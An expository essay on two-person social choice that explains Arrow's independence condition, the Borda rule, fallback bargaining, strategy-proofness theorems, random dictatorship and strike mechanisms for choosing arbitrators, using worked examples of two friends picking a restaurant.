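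This is a good argument for ignoring restaurants that have closed, but independence also excludes opinions about restaurants that are open. Gerry Mackie makes this point about the 2000 American presidential election. It seems right to compare George W. Bush and Al Gore without considering what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, but it is less clear that their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was also running, should be excluded.

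Maskin's *A Modified Version of Arrow's IIA Condition* gives a stronger defence of independence, arguing that it prevents vote-splitting. Suppose the friends rank restaurants by the number of first places. If their rankings are bca and cba, b and c tie. If the first friend then decides that a is best, making the rankings abc and cba, c moves ahead of b, even though neither friend has changed their mind about b and c.

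Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, nevertheless considers Arrow's condition too strict, because it prevents a rule from responding to how strongly people prefer one option to another. He proposes a modified condition, which Gendler (2024) explains in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*. Under this condition, the group's order of two options may depend on how each person ranks them and on how many other options that person puts between them. The Borda rule meets it. When the second friend's ranking changes from bca to bac, c is no longer between b and a, so the result for a and b may change. The modified condition still prevents the vote-splitting in the example above, because both friends keep b and c next to each other throughout.

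For two people and three restaurants, Maskin's condition leads directly to the Borda rule if we also require Pareto, anonymity and neutrality and leave out indifference. If the friends disagree about two options and put them equally far apart, exchanging the friends and the options' names shows that the options must tie. The only other conflicts are those in which one friend puts the options one place apart and the other puts them two places apart. There are three ways to settle these:

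- If they are ties, we have majority rule, which isn't transitive.
- If the friend with the smaller gap wins, the rankings abc and bca put a above b, b above c, and c above a, which is a cycle.
- If the friend with the larger gap wins, we get the Borda ranking in every profile.

The general results are less simple. *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024) notes that Maskin's setting has a continuum of voters. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves a version for a finite number of voters and more than three options. For three options, however, Gendler constructs rules that meet the modified condition but are far from the Borda rule, though he also finds cases in which only the Borda rule works.

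Counting the options between a and b is a crude way to measure how strongly someone prefers one to the other. If four more Cuban restaurants opened and the second friend put them all between b and a, the gap would grow from two places to six, even though that friend's feelings about a and b might not have changed. The second friend could also create a gap by pretending to like Cuban food.

Others have looked for weaker versions of independence that use different information. Marc Fleurbaey gives an example in which Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. Should Bob give Ann one apple and one orange? Ann will always want this and Bob never will, so under Arrow's independence the answer can't depend on their other tastes.

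But suppose each of them likes the two baskets equally. Then neither envies the other, and the transfer would upset a fair division. If their tastes were different, both might think that Bob has the better basket now and that the transfer would make the baskets equally good. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how Ann and Bob would rank a third option, exchanging baskets. Fleurbaey therefore recommends *weak independence*, which lets the group's order of two options also depend on which other options each person finds as good as one of those two.

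Weak independence helps when people divide things like fruit, but not when the friends choose among three restaurants and neither is ever indifferent between two of them. With no equally good options to consider, weak independence is as restrictive as Arrow's condition, so the proof still works.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) argues that even small changes to Arrow's conditions make it possible to combine preferences. It discusses an earlier proposal that applies independence only to *redundant* options. An option is redundant if there is some lottery over the others that everyone finds exactly as good. If the first friend's ranking is abc, c isn't redundant, because that friend likes it less than any lottery between a and b. Opinions about c could therefore affect the order of a and b. This approach needs more information than Arrow's because the friends would have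 to compare lotteries as well as restaurants.

### When one winner is enough

The friends will eat at only one restaurant, so they may not need a group ranking. James Buchanan criticised Arrow in 1954 for expecting groups to have the consistent preferences we expect of individuals. Arrow later replied that transitivity prevents the choice from depending on the order in which the options are compared. If the friends compare two restaurants first and then compare the winner with the third, the result shouldn't depend on which two they started with.

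However, asking for a single winner leads to a similar impossibility. Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1977 for rules that are resolute, efficient and *monotonic*. A rule is monotonic if a winning option still wins when rankings change, as long as nobody moves it below an option they had ranked it above. With three or more options and no indifference, every rule with all three properties has one person whose favourite it always picks.

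To prove the theorem for two people and three options, suppose the rankings are abc and bac. An efficient rule must pick a or b, so let it pick a.

1. Change the second person's ranking to bca. Both people prefer b to c, so the winner is still a or b. If it were b, changing the ranking back to bac would leave b the winner, because b would stay at the top for the second person. But a wins there, so a must win here too, even though the second person ranks it last. By monotonicity, a now wins whenever it is the first person's favourite.
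2. Consider the rankings cab and bca. Both people prefer c to a, so b or c wins. If b won despite being last for the first person, it would win whenever it was the second person's favourite. But a wins when the rankings are abc and bca, so c must win here.
3. By monotonicity, c also wins if the first person's ranking is cba. Repeating step 1 with a and c exchanged shows that c wins whenever it is the first person's favourite. Steps 2 and 3 with b and c exchanged show the same for b.

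If the rule had picked b at the start, the second person would have been the dictator.

The Borda rule fails monotonicity for much the same reason it fails independence, although monotonicity sounds milder. Suppose the first friend breaks ties. With the rankings abc and bca, b wins. If the second friend's ranking becomes bac, a and b tie, and the first friend chooses a. Yet the second friend still ranks b first, and the first friend's ranking hasn't changed. Anyone who thinks the position of c is useful evidence of how strongly the second friend prefers b to a has the same reason to reject monotonicity as to reject independence.

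### When the group ranking may have gaps

The friends could instead keep the group ranking but require transitivity only when the ranking puts one option strictly above another. Then c can tie with both a and b even if a is above b. Amartya Sen showed that a rule can meet this weaker requirement together with all of Arrow's other conditions.

Allan Gibbard then showed that every such rule is an *oligarchy*. The group ranks one option above another whenever everyone in a fixed set of people, the oligarchs, prefers it, and never does so if any oligarch strictly prefers the other. With two people, the oligarchs are either both people or just one of them, who is then a dictator.

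The table of 36 profiles shows why no other rule is possible. Each step that spread the first person's victories used only strict preferences, so settling one conflict in someone's favour still makes that person a dictator. The only other rule settles none of the conflicts, which leaves three of the 729 rules instead of two. The same argument applies if the group ranking is incomplete and leaves options unranked when the friends disagree.

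When both friends are oligarchs and neither is ever indifferent, this rule is the same as majority rule. In effect, they list the Pareto-efficient options without choosing among them. The economist Charles Plott's work on choice procedures suggests one advantage, which is that the friends will end up with the same restaurants however they divide up a long list. They can split it into smaller groups, remove the inefficient options from each, and then compare the rest.

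Sen recommended accepting incomplete rankings. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025), which concerns population ethics, objects that under some standard assumptions this gives everyone a kind of veto. In a large society, one person could prevent the group from preferring an option that almost everyone else supports. This is less troubling for two friends, because overruling one means siding with the other, and the rule has no information about who has more at stake. But the rule also doesn't distinguish good compromises from bad ones. If the friends' rankings over five restaurants are abcde and ebcda, the efficient options are a, b and e. The rule doesn't rank b, which both friends put second, above a or e, each of which is one friend's favourite and the other's last choice.

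## Rules that find a compromise from rankings

If the friends rank five options abcde and ebcda, most people would choose b, which both friends rank second. A rule called *fallback bargaining* finds such compromises from rankings alone, without adding up points.

### Going down both rankings together

In *Fallback Bargaining*, Brams and Kilgour (2001) describe a procedure in which both people lower their demands at the same pace. In the first round, each friend accepts only their favourite. If the favourites differ, each also accepts their second choice, then their third, and so on, until some restaurant is acceptable to both. If two restaurants become acceptable to both in the same round, they tie.

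The rule has several names. Leonid Hurwicz and Murat Sertel had proposed it in 1997 as the "Kant–Rawls social compromise", and Kıbrıs and Sertel (2007), in *Bargaining over a finite set of alternatives*, call it the "unanimity compromise". The philosopher John Rawls judged social arrangements by how they treat the worst-off, and we can describe the rule in a similar way. Take the worse of the two places that each option has in the rankings, and choose the option for which this worse place is highest. The result is the same, because both friends accept an option by round *k* exactly when neither ranks it below *k*th. (The maximin rule does the same with ratings.)

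The winner is always efficient. If both friends prefer b to c, b's worse place is higher than c's, so c can't win. There are also never more than two winners, because an option that wins in round *k* must be somebody's *k*th choice, and each friend has only one. If it were neither friend's *k*th choice, both would have accepted it earlier.

In the table, the first person's ranking is abc again.

| Second person's ranking | Acceptable to both in round 1 | Acceptable to both in round 2 | Fallback bargaining | Borda rule |
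|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | a | – | a | a |
| acb | a | – | a | a |
| bac | none | a, b | a and b tie | a and b tie |
| bca | none | b | b | b |
| cab | none | a | a | a |
| cba | none | b | b | all three tie |

Fallback bargaining picks a single winner in 30 of the 36 profiles, compared with 24 for the Borda rule. Fallback bargaining ties only in profiles like abc and bac, where equal treatment makes a tie unavoidable.

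With four restaurants, this rule sometimes ties unnecessarily. If the rankings are abcd and cdba, both b and c become acceptable in round 3, although the Borda rule picks c. We could break the tie by also comparing each restaurant's better position in the two rankings. This would favour c, because it is one friend's first choice and b is nobody's. But if restaurant d then closed, the rankings would become abc and cba and b would win, even though both friends prefer c to d.

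### Where it differs from the Borda rule

Suppose the rankings are abcde and edcab.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the first ranking | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Place in the second ranking | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Borda points | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Round in which both accept it | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The Borda rule picks a and fallback bargaining picks c. Going from c to a would move the first friend up two places and the second friend down one, which is a net gain of one place under the Borda rule. Fallback bargaining picks c because it gives both friends their third choice, while a would give the second friend their fourth.

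The Borda rule chooses the option with the best total rank, while fallback bargaining makes the result as good as possible for whoever ranks it lower. As Brams and Kilgour put it, the result of fallback bargaining is "at least middling in everybody's ranking". Two lists that each contain more than half the options must overlap, so with 101 restaurants the friends agree by round 51. Under the Borda rule, one friend could get their hundredth choice. This happens if the first friend ranks a first and b second, the second friend ranks a hundredth and b last, and the two rank the other 99 in opposite orders.

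Fallback bargaining has an equally extreme weakness. Suppose both friends rank one of the 101 restaurants 51st, and another is the first friend's favourite and the second friend's 52nd choice. If the second friend's top 50 are the first friend's bottom 50, fallback bargaining picks the restaurant they both rank 51st. Compared with choosing the first friend's favourite, this leaves the first friend 50 places worse off and the second friend one place better off. If a place is worth roughly the same to each of them, the first friend loses far more than the second gains.

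### Equal losses

In fallback bargaining, both friends lower their demands at the same pace, but one may end up conceding more than the other. For example, if their rankings are abcde and cedba, c wins in round 3, so the first friend gives up two places and the second gives up none.

A rule could instead choose the option that makes the two friends' losses as equal as possible, where each friend's loss is the number of places the option sits below their favourite. Such a rule should consider only efficient options. Otherwise, with the rankings abc and bac, it picks c because both friends lose two places, even though both rank it last.

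Even then, equalizing losses can conflict with giving both people a decent result. *Two principles for two-person social choice* considers a principle called *minimal Rawlsianism*, under which the chosen options must be in the upper half of both rankings, and proves it incompatible with one version of the equal-loss principle. Suppose two friends rank seven restaurants abcdefg and defgcab. Option c is two places below the first friend's favorite and four places below the second's, a difference of two, and every other option has a difference of at least three. But the second friend ranks c fifth, in the lower half. Fallback bargaining picks d, which the first friend ranks fourth and the second ranks first.

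Cailloux, Núñez and Sanver (2024) report that the two ideas are compatible if a rule equalises losses only among options in the upper half of both rankings. In the example, this leaves only d. However, the size of the upper half depends on how many bad restaurants are on the list. If we add two that both friends rank last, the upper half grows from four places to five, so c also qualifies and the rule picks it.

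### The conditions behind the rule

Kıbrıs and Sertel prove that fallback bargaining is the only anonymous, neutral and efficient rule that meets two further conditions. The first is that if new restaurants open that both friends prefer to the current winner, both must end up better off. They call this monotonicity, but it is different from the monotonicity in Muller and Satterthwaite's theorem. The second is that a winner with the same place in both rankings must still win if one friend moves it up, or rearranges the options above it or those below it.

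The theorem holds only if the second condition is read more narrowly than it is worded, because the exact wording also lets a friend make several of these changes at once. For example, c wins with the rankings abcde and edcab. If the second friend's ranking becomes ecadb, c has moved up, but a has also passed d, and now a and c tie.

de Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in *Reason-based choice*, reach the same rule from the psychology of individual choice. Suppose someone is choosing between two apartments at the same price, one closer to work and the other near better schools. In experiments, adding a third option that is worse than one of the two on both criteria makes most people choose the one that beats it. Adding a more extreme option makes most people choose whichever is now in the middle. De Clippel and Eliaz model such a person as two bargainers, one for each criterion, and note that the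 same mathematics applies to two real people.

They keep anonymity and neutrality, require the rule to ignore options that aren't on the list, and add five conditions:

- *Efficiency*, as before.
- *Attraction.* If a new option is worse for both people than some current winner, the new winners are exactly the old winners that both people prefer to it.
- *No better compromise.* Two options can't both win if a third lies between them in both rankings.
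- *Removing an alternative.* If we remove an option that wasn't the only winner, at least one of the old winners still wins.
- *Symmetry.* If two options tie and removing some third option would make the first stop winning, there must also be a third option whose removal would make the second stop winning.

Only fallback bargaining meets all the conditions. The Borda rule fails only "no better compromise", because with the rankings abc and cba it ties all three options, even though b lies between a and c in both rankings.

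Attraction is the hardest condition to defend as fair, because nobody should choose the new option. De Clippel and Eliaz think attraction can help two people resolve an impasse. Suppose a and b tie, and the friends then learn of restaurant c, making their rankings acb and bac. Attraction requires a to win. The argument for this is the same as for letting the Borda rule use c's position, and it has the same weakness.

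Fallback bargaining gives up several other conditions, including the monotonicity in Muller and Satterthwaite's theorem. With the rankings abcde and cedba, c wins. If the second friend moves a up to second place, a wins in round 2, even though c is still that friend's favourite. Kıbrıs and Sertel reply that a has become the better compromise, since one friend now ranks it first and the other second. This is convincing, but it also means that a second friend who really ranks a second can get c instead by ranking a last.

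Fallback bargaining can also leave someone worse off than having no agreement. Suppose the friends stay at home (h) if they can't agree, and their rankings are abcdeh and ehdcba. Fallback bargaining ties c and d, although the second friend would rather stay at home than go to either. Kıbrıs and Sertel's *rational compromise* first removes every option that either person likes less than disagreement. This leaves only e, the first friend's least favourite restaurant, so a friend who is happy to stay at home gains a great deal from this rule.

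Fallback bargaining also fails contraction independence, because removing options that didn't win can change the winner. This failure matters most in practice, since somebody has to decide which options are on the list.

### Whoever writes the list

With the rankings abc and cba, fallback bargaining picks b. Suppose the first friend, who wants Armenian food, adds two more Armenian restaurants, x and y, which both friends like slightly less than a. The rankings become axybc and cbaxy. In round 3 the first friend accepts a, x and y, and the second accepts c, b and a, so a wins. The result has changed from b to a even though neither friend has changed their mind about a, b or c.

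Adding only x would have produced a tie between a and b, and adding y then breaks the tie through the attraction condition. The Borda rule can be manipulated in the same way, with its result changing from a tie between all three restaurants to a win for a.

One defence is to remove inefficient options before starting, which eliminates x and y, so b wins again. But this can also discard useful information. With the rankings abcde and cedba, both friends prefer c to d and to e. Removing d and e leaves abc and cba, so b wins instead of c. The second friend then gets their fourth choice out of five instead of their favourite, which breaks the guarantee of a middling result.

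The defence also fails against efficient additions. Suppose the rankings are again abc and cba, and the second friend adds p and q, which both friends place between b and c. The rankings become abpqc and cqpba. No option is inefficient, because the friends disagree about every pair. The winner is now p, which the second friend prefers to b, because adding options towards one end of the list moves the middle towards that end.

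The same difficulty appears when there are infinitely many options, such as every possible level of a tax. Echenique and Núñez score a policy for each person by the share of all policies that the person likes no better, rather than by its place in that person's ranking. They then choose the policy whose lower score is highest. Suppose policies run from 0 to 1, and Caesar always prefers a lower number while Bibulus prefers a higher one. At policy *x*, Caesar's score is 1 − *x* and Bibulus's is *x*, so the compromise is 0.5.

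A "share" of infinitely many policies depends on how much weight each range of policies has. If three-quarters of the weight is spread evenly over the policies above 0.5, the compromise moves to two-thirds. Echenique and Núñez allow almost any weighting, and they regard a common scale as a strength because it makes the two people's gains and losses comparable. But Caesar and Bibulus would have good reason to argue about the weights. The friends can probably protect themselves best by fixing the list with a simple test, such as including every restaurant within ten minutes' walk, before either of them ranks anything.

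### Reaching the compromise by negotiation

The friends could also reach the same result by making offers, without someone collecting both rankings and applying the rule. In a procedure that Nejat Anbarci introduced, they take turns proposing a restaurant. If the other friend accepts, they go there. If the other friend rejects it, that restaurant is eliminated. Once only one restaurant is left, they go to that one.

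Hazon, Erlich and colleagues (2024), in *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences*, analyse this procedure when both people prefer any agreement to none. With five restaurants, each friend can refuse two offers before only one restaurant is left, and so can avoid their two least favourite. If the rankings are abcde and edcab, the first friend can avoid d and e and the second can avoid a and b, which leaves c. If both know each other's rankings, they can reach c by always proposing the remaining restaurant the other likes least. The first proposes b, the second e, the first a and the second d. They refuse all four offers and go to c.

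Hazon and colleagues prove that when both friends play optimally, the result is always a possible outcome of fallback bargaining. If fallback bargaining gives a tie, the result can depend on who proposes first. Suppose the rankings are abc and bac, and the first friend starts by proposing c. The second refuses and must then propose a or b. The first friend accepts if the proposal is a and refuses if it is b, so a wins either way. If the second friend had started, b would have won, so tossing a coin for the first move would treat them equally.

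Hazon and colleagues describe their result as the first link between such a game and the rational compromise, but in 2012 de Clippel and Eliaz had already credited Anbarci with essentially the same result. Hazon and colleagues also add simpler strategies that take much less calculation, and they analyze the case where neither person knows the other's ranking. No pair of strategies is then optimal for every pair of rankings, but each person can still avoid roughly the bottom half of their own list.

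They also tested the procedure with 150 people, who negotiated with each other or with a computer program that played the optimal strategy. The ten test cases varied in how much the two sides disagreed. People often departed from the optimal strategy but still tended to reach the result it predicts. The program did significantly better than the human negotiators. These results are encouraging, but the prediction applies when people know each other's rankings, and friends choosing a restaurant may have to guess them.

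A quicker method is for one side to name a shortlist of candidates and the other to pick one. With the rankings abcde and edcab and a shortlist of three, the first friend would name a, b and c, and the second would choose c. Barberà and Coelho (2022), in *Compromising on Compromising Rules*, propose three shortlist procedures in which the two sides also help to decide who names the shortlist and how long it is. All three lead to the fallback result. They describe the procedures as robust to the strategic inclusion of candidates, but adding candidates can still change the result. Any procedure that reaches the fallback result must pick b from the Armenian, Burmese and Cuban restaurants, but a once x and y are added.

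Echenique and Núñez extend the shortlist idea to infinitely many policies with a game they call the *multimatum*. Caesar offers a set of policies. Bibulus either picks one or replies with a set of his own, which must be at least as large, and Caesar must then pick from that. If Caesar offers only the policies from 0 to 0.4, Bibulus does best to reply with those from 0.6 to 1, and Caesar has to settle for 0.6. If Caesar offers everything from 0 to 0.5, Bibulus can't do better than 0.5 by replying, so he takes it. The less Caesar offers, the less Bibulus has to offer in return, so Caesar does best to offer enough to reach the compromise. The referee doesn't need to know what either consul wants but must measure the size of each set, so the two sides must agree on the weights before they start.

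## Misreported preferences and procedures that withstand them

A rule that combines rankings fairly can still give a bad result if the friends misreport their rankings. Suppose they really rank the restaurants abc and bac, so that fallback bargaining ties a and b. If the second friend claims to rank them bca, b wins outright, which that friend prefers to a tie. The first friend can likewise make a win by claiming acb. But if both lie, the Cuban restaurant, c, wins because it is the only one in the top two of both reported rankings, even though both friends like it least. Under the Borda rule, the same two lies tie all three restaurants.

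A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can ever gain by reporting false preferences. Under such a rule, neither friend needs to guess what the other will report, and being good at guessing gives no advantage.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that ordinary voting rules can't be strategy-proof. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved it. They showed that if a rule always names exactly one winner and at least three options can win, it is strategy-proof only if one person is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

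An example with two people and three restaurants shows why. Assume a rule is efficient and strategy-proof. If the two people rank the restaurants abc and bac, the rule must pick a or b. Suppose it picks a.

The second person prefers b, so no report of theirs can produce b while the first person reports abc. Now let the second person's ranking be bca. Both people prefer b to c, so c can't win, and neither can b. So a wins, although the second person ranks it last. They would gain from any report that changed the result, so no report can change it. The first person therefore gets a by reporting abc, whatever the second reports. If the first person's ranking is acb, a must also win, because otherwise they would gain by reporting abc.

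The rest follows the proof of Muller and Satterthwaite's theorem, because every strategy-proof rule is monotonic in their sense. With the rankings cab and bca, for example, an efficient rule must pick b or c. If it picked b, the first person could report abc and get a, which they prefer to b, so the rule must pick c. The proof then extends this to all three restaurants, so the first person's top choice always wins and they are a dictator. If the rule had picked b at the start, the second person would have been the dictator.

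The general theorem doesn't assume efficiency, because strategy-proofness already implies most of it. Suppose a wins at some profile, and the first person's ranking then changes so that a is at the top. If a no longer won, the first person could make it win by reporting the old ranking, which strategy-proofness rules out. The same argument applies when the second person's ranking changes to put a at the top. So a shared favourite always wins if it can win at any profile, and a similar argument excludes other inefficient results.

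With only two options, the friends can vote honestly and settle disagreements by alphabetical order, since voting for the restaurant they like less never helps. With three, they could do the same after taking the Cuban restaurant off the list in advance, but then they couldn't go there even if both liked it best. Ratings don't solve the problem either, because Gibbard's 1973 proof covers any procedure without chance in which people choose among actions, whether they submit rankings, ratings or bids. If at least three results are possible and nobody is a dictator, someone's best action sometimes depends on what the other person does.

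### Letting a coin choose the dictator

Gibbard extended his theorem to lotteries in 1977. As *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) explains, every strategy-proof random rule is a mixture of two kinds of simpler rule. *Unilateral* rules use only one person's report, and *duple* rules allow only two options to win. If the random rule must also be efficient, it can mix only dictatorships. If it must also treat people equally, only one rule remains, which *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) calls *random dictatorship*. Two friends choosing a restaurant would flip a fair coin to decide whose favourite wins. Neither has any reason to lie, because each friend's report matters only if the coin picks them, and then they get the restaurant they named.

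Ensuring honesty this way can leave both friends worse off than a compromise would. Suppose the rankings are abc and cba, and each friend values their own favourite at 1, the other's at 0 and the Burmese restaurant, b, at 0.9. The coin toss gives each of them 0.5 on average, while going to b would give each of them 0.9, so before the toss both would rather agree on b. Random dictatorship still counts as efficient because, once the coin has landed, no other restaurant would be better for both friends.

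A duple rule does better here. The friends could draw two of the three restaurants at random, vote between them, and toss a coin if they disagree. This rule is also anonymous and strategy-proof. With the rankings abc and cba, each restaurant has one chance in three, so each friend can expect about 0.63. Each restaurant's chance is always proportional to its Borda points. A friend can gain by lying under the Borda rule, but not when the points are used as tickets in a raffle. The duple rule is inefficient, because if both friends rank the restaurants abc, they still go to b one time in three.

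Asking how much the friends like each restaurant doesn't improve on the coin. Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that even when people report cardinal preferences, a strategy-proof rule that always selects a shared favourite must be a random dictatorship, with a fair or biased coin. Rules that use the ratings to find a compromise can therefore be manipulated. Suppose the friends toss a coin between their favourites unless both rate some third restaurant above 0.5, in which case they go there. The second friend rates c at 1, b at 0.9 and a at 0. The first friend's real favourite is b, and they rate c at 0. If the first friend answers honestly, the coin decides between b and c, which gives them an expected rating of 0.5. If they instead claim that a is their favourite and rate b at 0.9, b becomes a third restaurant that both rate above 0.5, so it is chosen for certain.

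One could require a rule to make honesty the best strategy only for people with certain kinds of ratings. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) studies this requirement for larger groups. When people value their first and second choices almost equally, which is often when a compromise is worth most, no efficient rule of this kind can be much more decisive than random dictatorship.

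### Preferences along a line

The impossibility results assume that people might rank the options in any order, but preferences about some choices follow a pattern. Suppose two people share a room, and their ideal temperatures are 19 and 23 degrees. Each likes a temperature less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. Duncan Black, who studied such preferences in the 1940s, called them *single-peaked*.

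If the two people's ideal temperatures are 19 and 23 and they set the thermostat to the average of their reports, honest reports give 21. But the second person can raise the setting to 23 by reporting 27, and the first can then bring it back to 21 by reporting 15. If the thermostat only accepts temperatures from 15 to 27, neither can exaggerate further. If the ideals are instead 22 and 23 and the second person again reports 27, the first can get exactly 22 by reporting 17, whereas honest reports would have given 22.5.

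Suppose they instead use the median, or middle value, of the two reported ideals and a fixed value of 21. With ideals of 19 and 23, the result is 21. The second person can't raise it by reporting 27, because 21 is still in the middle, and a report below 21 would make the room colder. With ideals of 22 and 23, the result is 22. The exaggerators reached the same temperatures, because 21 is halfway between the thermostat's limits, but with the median neither person has to exaggerate or know the other's ideal.

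Moulin proved in 1980 that for two people, every anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof rule based on their ideals takes this form, with some fixed number in place of 21. If that number is 15, the rule always picks the lower ideal, and if it is 27, the higher one. The rule treats the two people alike and avoids ties by favouring some temperatures over others, so it isn't neutral.

The same method can work for restaurants. Suppose a is cheap, b mid-priced and c expensive, and neither friend ever ranks b last. With b as the fixed value, the rule picks the friends' shared favourite if they have one, and otherwise b. But if the first friend likes street food and feasts but dislikes anything in between, their ranking might be acb. If the second friend's ranking is cba, the rule picks b, and the first friend can get c instead by claiming that it is their favourite.

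Kirneva and Núñez (2021), in *Voting by Simultaneous Vetoes*, point out that many decisions have more than one dimension. A company choosing a headquarters cares about local workers and taxes, and an academic department wants a candidate who is strong and also a good fit. The designer of a real procedure has to work with the preferences people already have and can't assign them single-peaked ones, as an experimenter can.

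### Good results without honesty

We could let people report whatever suits them and design the procedure so that the result is still good, instead of making honesty everyone's best strategy. We usually predict that they will reach a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of actions where neither person can gain by changing only their own. A procedure *implements* a rule if it always has an equilibrium and its equilibria produce exactly the results that the rule allows.

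Even this seemingly less demanding requirement leads to another impossibility result for two people, which *Price & Choose* (2022) attributes to Hurwicz and Schmeidler (1978) and Maskin (1999). If the two can't pay each other, dictatorship is the only efficient rule that a procedure can implement. Procedures can implement more rules for larger groups, partly because two people whose reports agree can expose a third who lies about the group's preferences, whereas there is no way to tell which of two people lied when they contradict each other. Moore and Repullo showed in 1988 that a procedure can implement any rule for two people if they can make payments and value money in the same simple way whatever option is chosen.

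*Veto-rank*, a common procedure for choosing an arbitrator, can select a candidate whom both sides like less than another. Each side vetoes just under half of the candidates and ranks the others, and the candidate with the best combined rank among those without a veto wins. *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, 2014) gives an example with five candidates, the rankings abcde and bacde, and two vetoes for each side. If both sides veto a and b, c wins. Neither side can bring back a or b by changing its own vetoes, because the other side's vetoes still stand, so this is an equilibrium even though both sides prefer a and b to c.

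Laslier, Núñez and Sanver (2021), in *A solution to the two-person implementation problem*, avoid such traps with a *strike mechanism*. Each person gets a fixed number of strikes, and both strike out options at the same time. A random draw then chooses among the options that remain. The two people's strikes add up to one fewer than the number of options. With 17 options, for example, Laslier and colleagues give each person eight strikes. With an even number of options, one person must have more strikes than the other.

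With three restaurants, each friend has one strike:

| | Second strikes a | Second strikes b | Second strikes c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First strikes a** | b or c | c | b |
| **First strikes b** | c | a or c | a |
| **First strikes c** | b | a | a or b |

If the rankings are abc and bac, this game has two equilibria. In one, the first friend strikes b and the second strikes c, so a wins. The second friend would prefer b, but the first has struck it, and striking a instead of c would leave only c. In the other, the first friend strikes c and the second strikes a, so b wins. If both strike c, either can do better by striking the other's favourite instead.

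By the same reasoning, every equilibrium is efficient, however many options there are. If both people strike the same option, at least two remain in the draw, and either person could do better by striking their least favorite of those instead. So in equilibrium they strike different options and only one, x, remains. Suppose both prefer another option, y, to x. One of them must have struck y, and that person could get y by striking x instead, so they were not in equilibrium.

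The draw therefore never takes place in equilibrium, but the threat of it makes the mechanism work. Each person can also avoid their worst options by striking them. The possible results are exactly the efficient options that are not among either person's worst *v*, where *v* is the number of strikes that person has. Laslier and colleagues call this a *Pareto-and-veto* rule. They prove that, under mild conditions on how people compare lotteries, no procedure can implement any other kind of efficient rule. Dictatorship is the extreme case where one person has all the strikes.

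Kirneva and Núñez extend the mechanism to larger groups and find that its equilibrium results are the ones people could reach by honestly striking their least favourite remaining option, one at a time, in some order. With the rankings abc and bac, if the first friend goes first, they strike c and the second friend strikes a, leaving b. If the second friend goes first, a is left.

The mechanism doesn't determine which equilibrium the friends play. If each strikes the other's favourite to try to secure their own, they end up at the Cuban restaurant, as they did when both lied under fallback bargaining. Each would then regret their strike. *Price & Choose* warns that Nash equilibrium often predicts behaviour poorly in experiments with simultaneous moves and lotteries.

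Striking in turn removes this risk. If the first friend starts, they strike b, the second strikes c, and a wins, so a coin toss should again decide who starts. Anbarci described the equilibria of alternate strikes for two people in 2006, and *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) links them to a rule called *veto by consumption*. Both people consume their least favourite remaining option at the same speed, and the last option to disappear wins.

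Two sides can also use strikes to choose a group, such as a jury. *Adversarial Selection* (2026) describes Flanagan's proposal to draw 2*c* + 1 random samples from a population and let each side veto *c* of them. Flanagan claims that the result varies less than with a purely random choice or the usual method, in which the sides strike individual jurors.

*Wost Case in Voting and Bargaining* (2021) compares what vetoes and random dictatorship guarantee each person when everyone else's preferences are as unfavourable as possible. With three people and six options, random dictatorship may give someone a one-third chance of their favourite and a two-thirds chance of their last choice. If each person instead vetoes one option and the winner is drawn at random from the rest, the worst case is an equal chance of their third, fourth and fifth choices. If two friends choosing among five restaurants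 strike out two each, both avoid their bottom two. If they toss a coin to decide who chooses, each has an even chance of getting their favourite, but may also have an even chance of getting their last choice.

### An experiment with arbitrators

A union and an employer choosing an arbitrator often know each other well and receive the same information about the candidates. De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight therefore think it reasonable to assume that each side knows the other's ranking. If both sides are honest, veto-rank picks an efficient candidate who is at least the middle choice of each. But a side may gain by misreporting its preferences. If the sides' rankings are abcde and bacde, honest reports produce a tie between a and b. The first side can make a win by vetoing b instead of d. If the second side also vetoes a instead of d, c wins, although both sides prefer a and b to c.

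De Clippel and colleagues also prove that no simultaneous procedure can solve this problem by always leading to one predictable result, even if that result is a lottery. The strike mechanism guarantees an efficient result that each side ranks at least as high as its middle choice. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the mechanism can have several equilibria with different winners.

They recommend *shortlisting*, in which one side lists just over half of the candidates and the other picks from the list. Among procedures with only two moves, this leads to the only rule that gives both guarantees whichever side starts. With five candidates, the first side's best strategy is to list its favorite of the other side's top three, along with the other side's bottom two. If the first side ranks the candidates abcde and the other ranks them bacde, the first lists a, d and e, and the other picks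 a. Moving first is an advantage here too.

Evidence from actual disputes suggests that people don't always report their preferences honestly. De Clippel and colleagues examined veto-rank cases from New Jersey between 1985 and 1996. In 249 instances, an employer considered the same two arbitrators in two different disputes, and neither was chosen in those disputes or in between. The employer reversed its ranking of the two in about a third of these instances. The reversals could be strategic, but an employer might also think that a different dispute calls for a different arbitrator.

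In an experiment at New York University, 158 students were assigned rankings of five options, so that their real preferences were known. A student's top-ranked option paid $1.00, and the others paid $0.75, $0.50, $0.25 and nothing. Veto-rank was used by 70 students and shortlisting by 88. They played 40 rounds, ten for each pair of rankings, with a new random partner every round.

In the table, a bad result is one that is inefficient or worse than someone's middle choice.

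| First player | Second player | Honest players under veto-rank | Bad results under veto-rank | Bad results under shortlisting | Bad results if everyone played at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abcde | edcba | 50% | 27% | 18% | 80% |
| abcde | bacde | 43% | 9% | 3% | 60% |
| abcde | cbade | 31% | 12% | 11% | 40% |
| abcde | ecabd | 26% | 21% | 10% | 60% |

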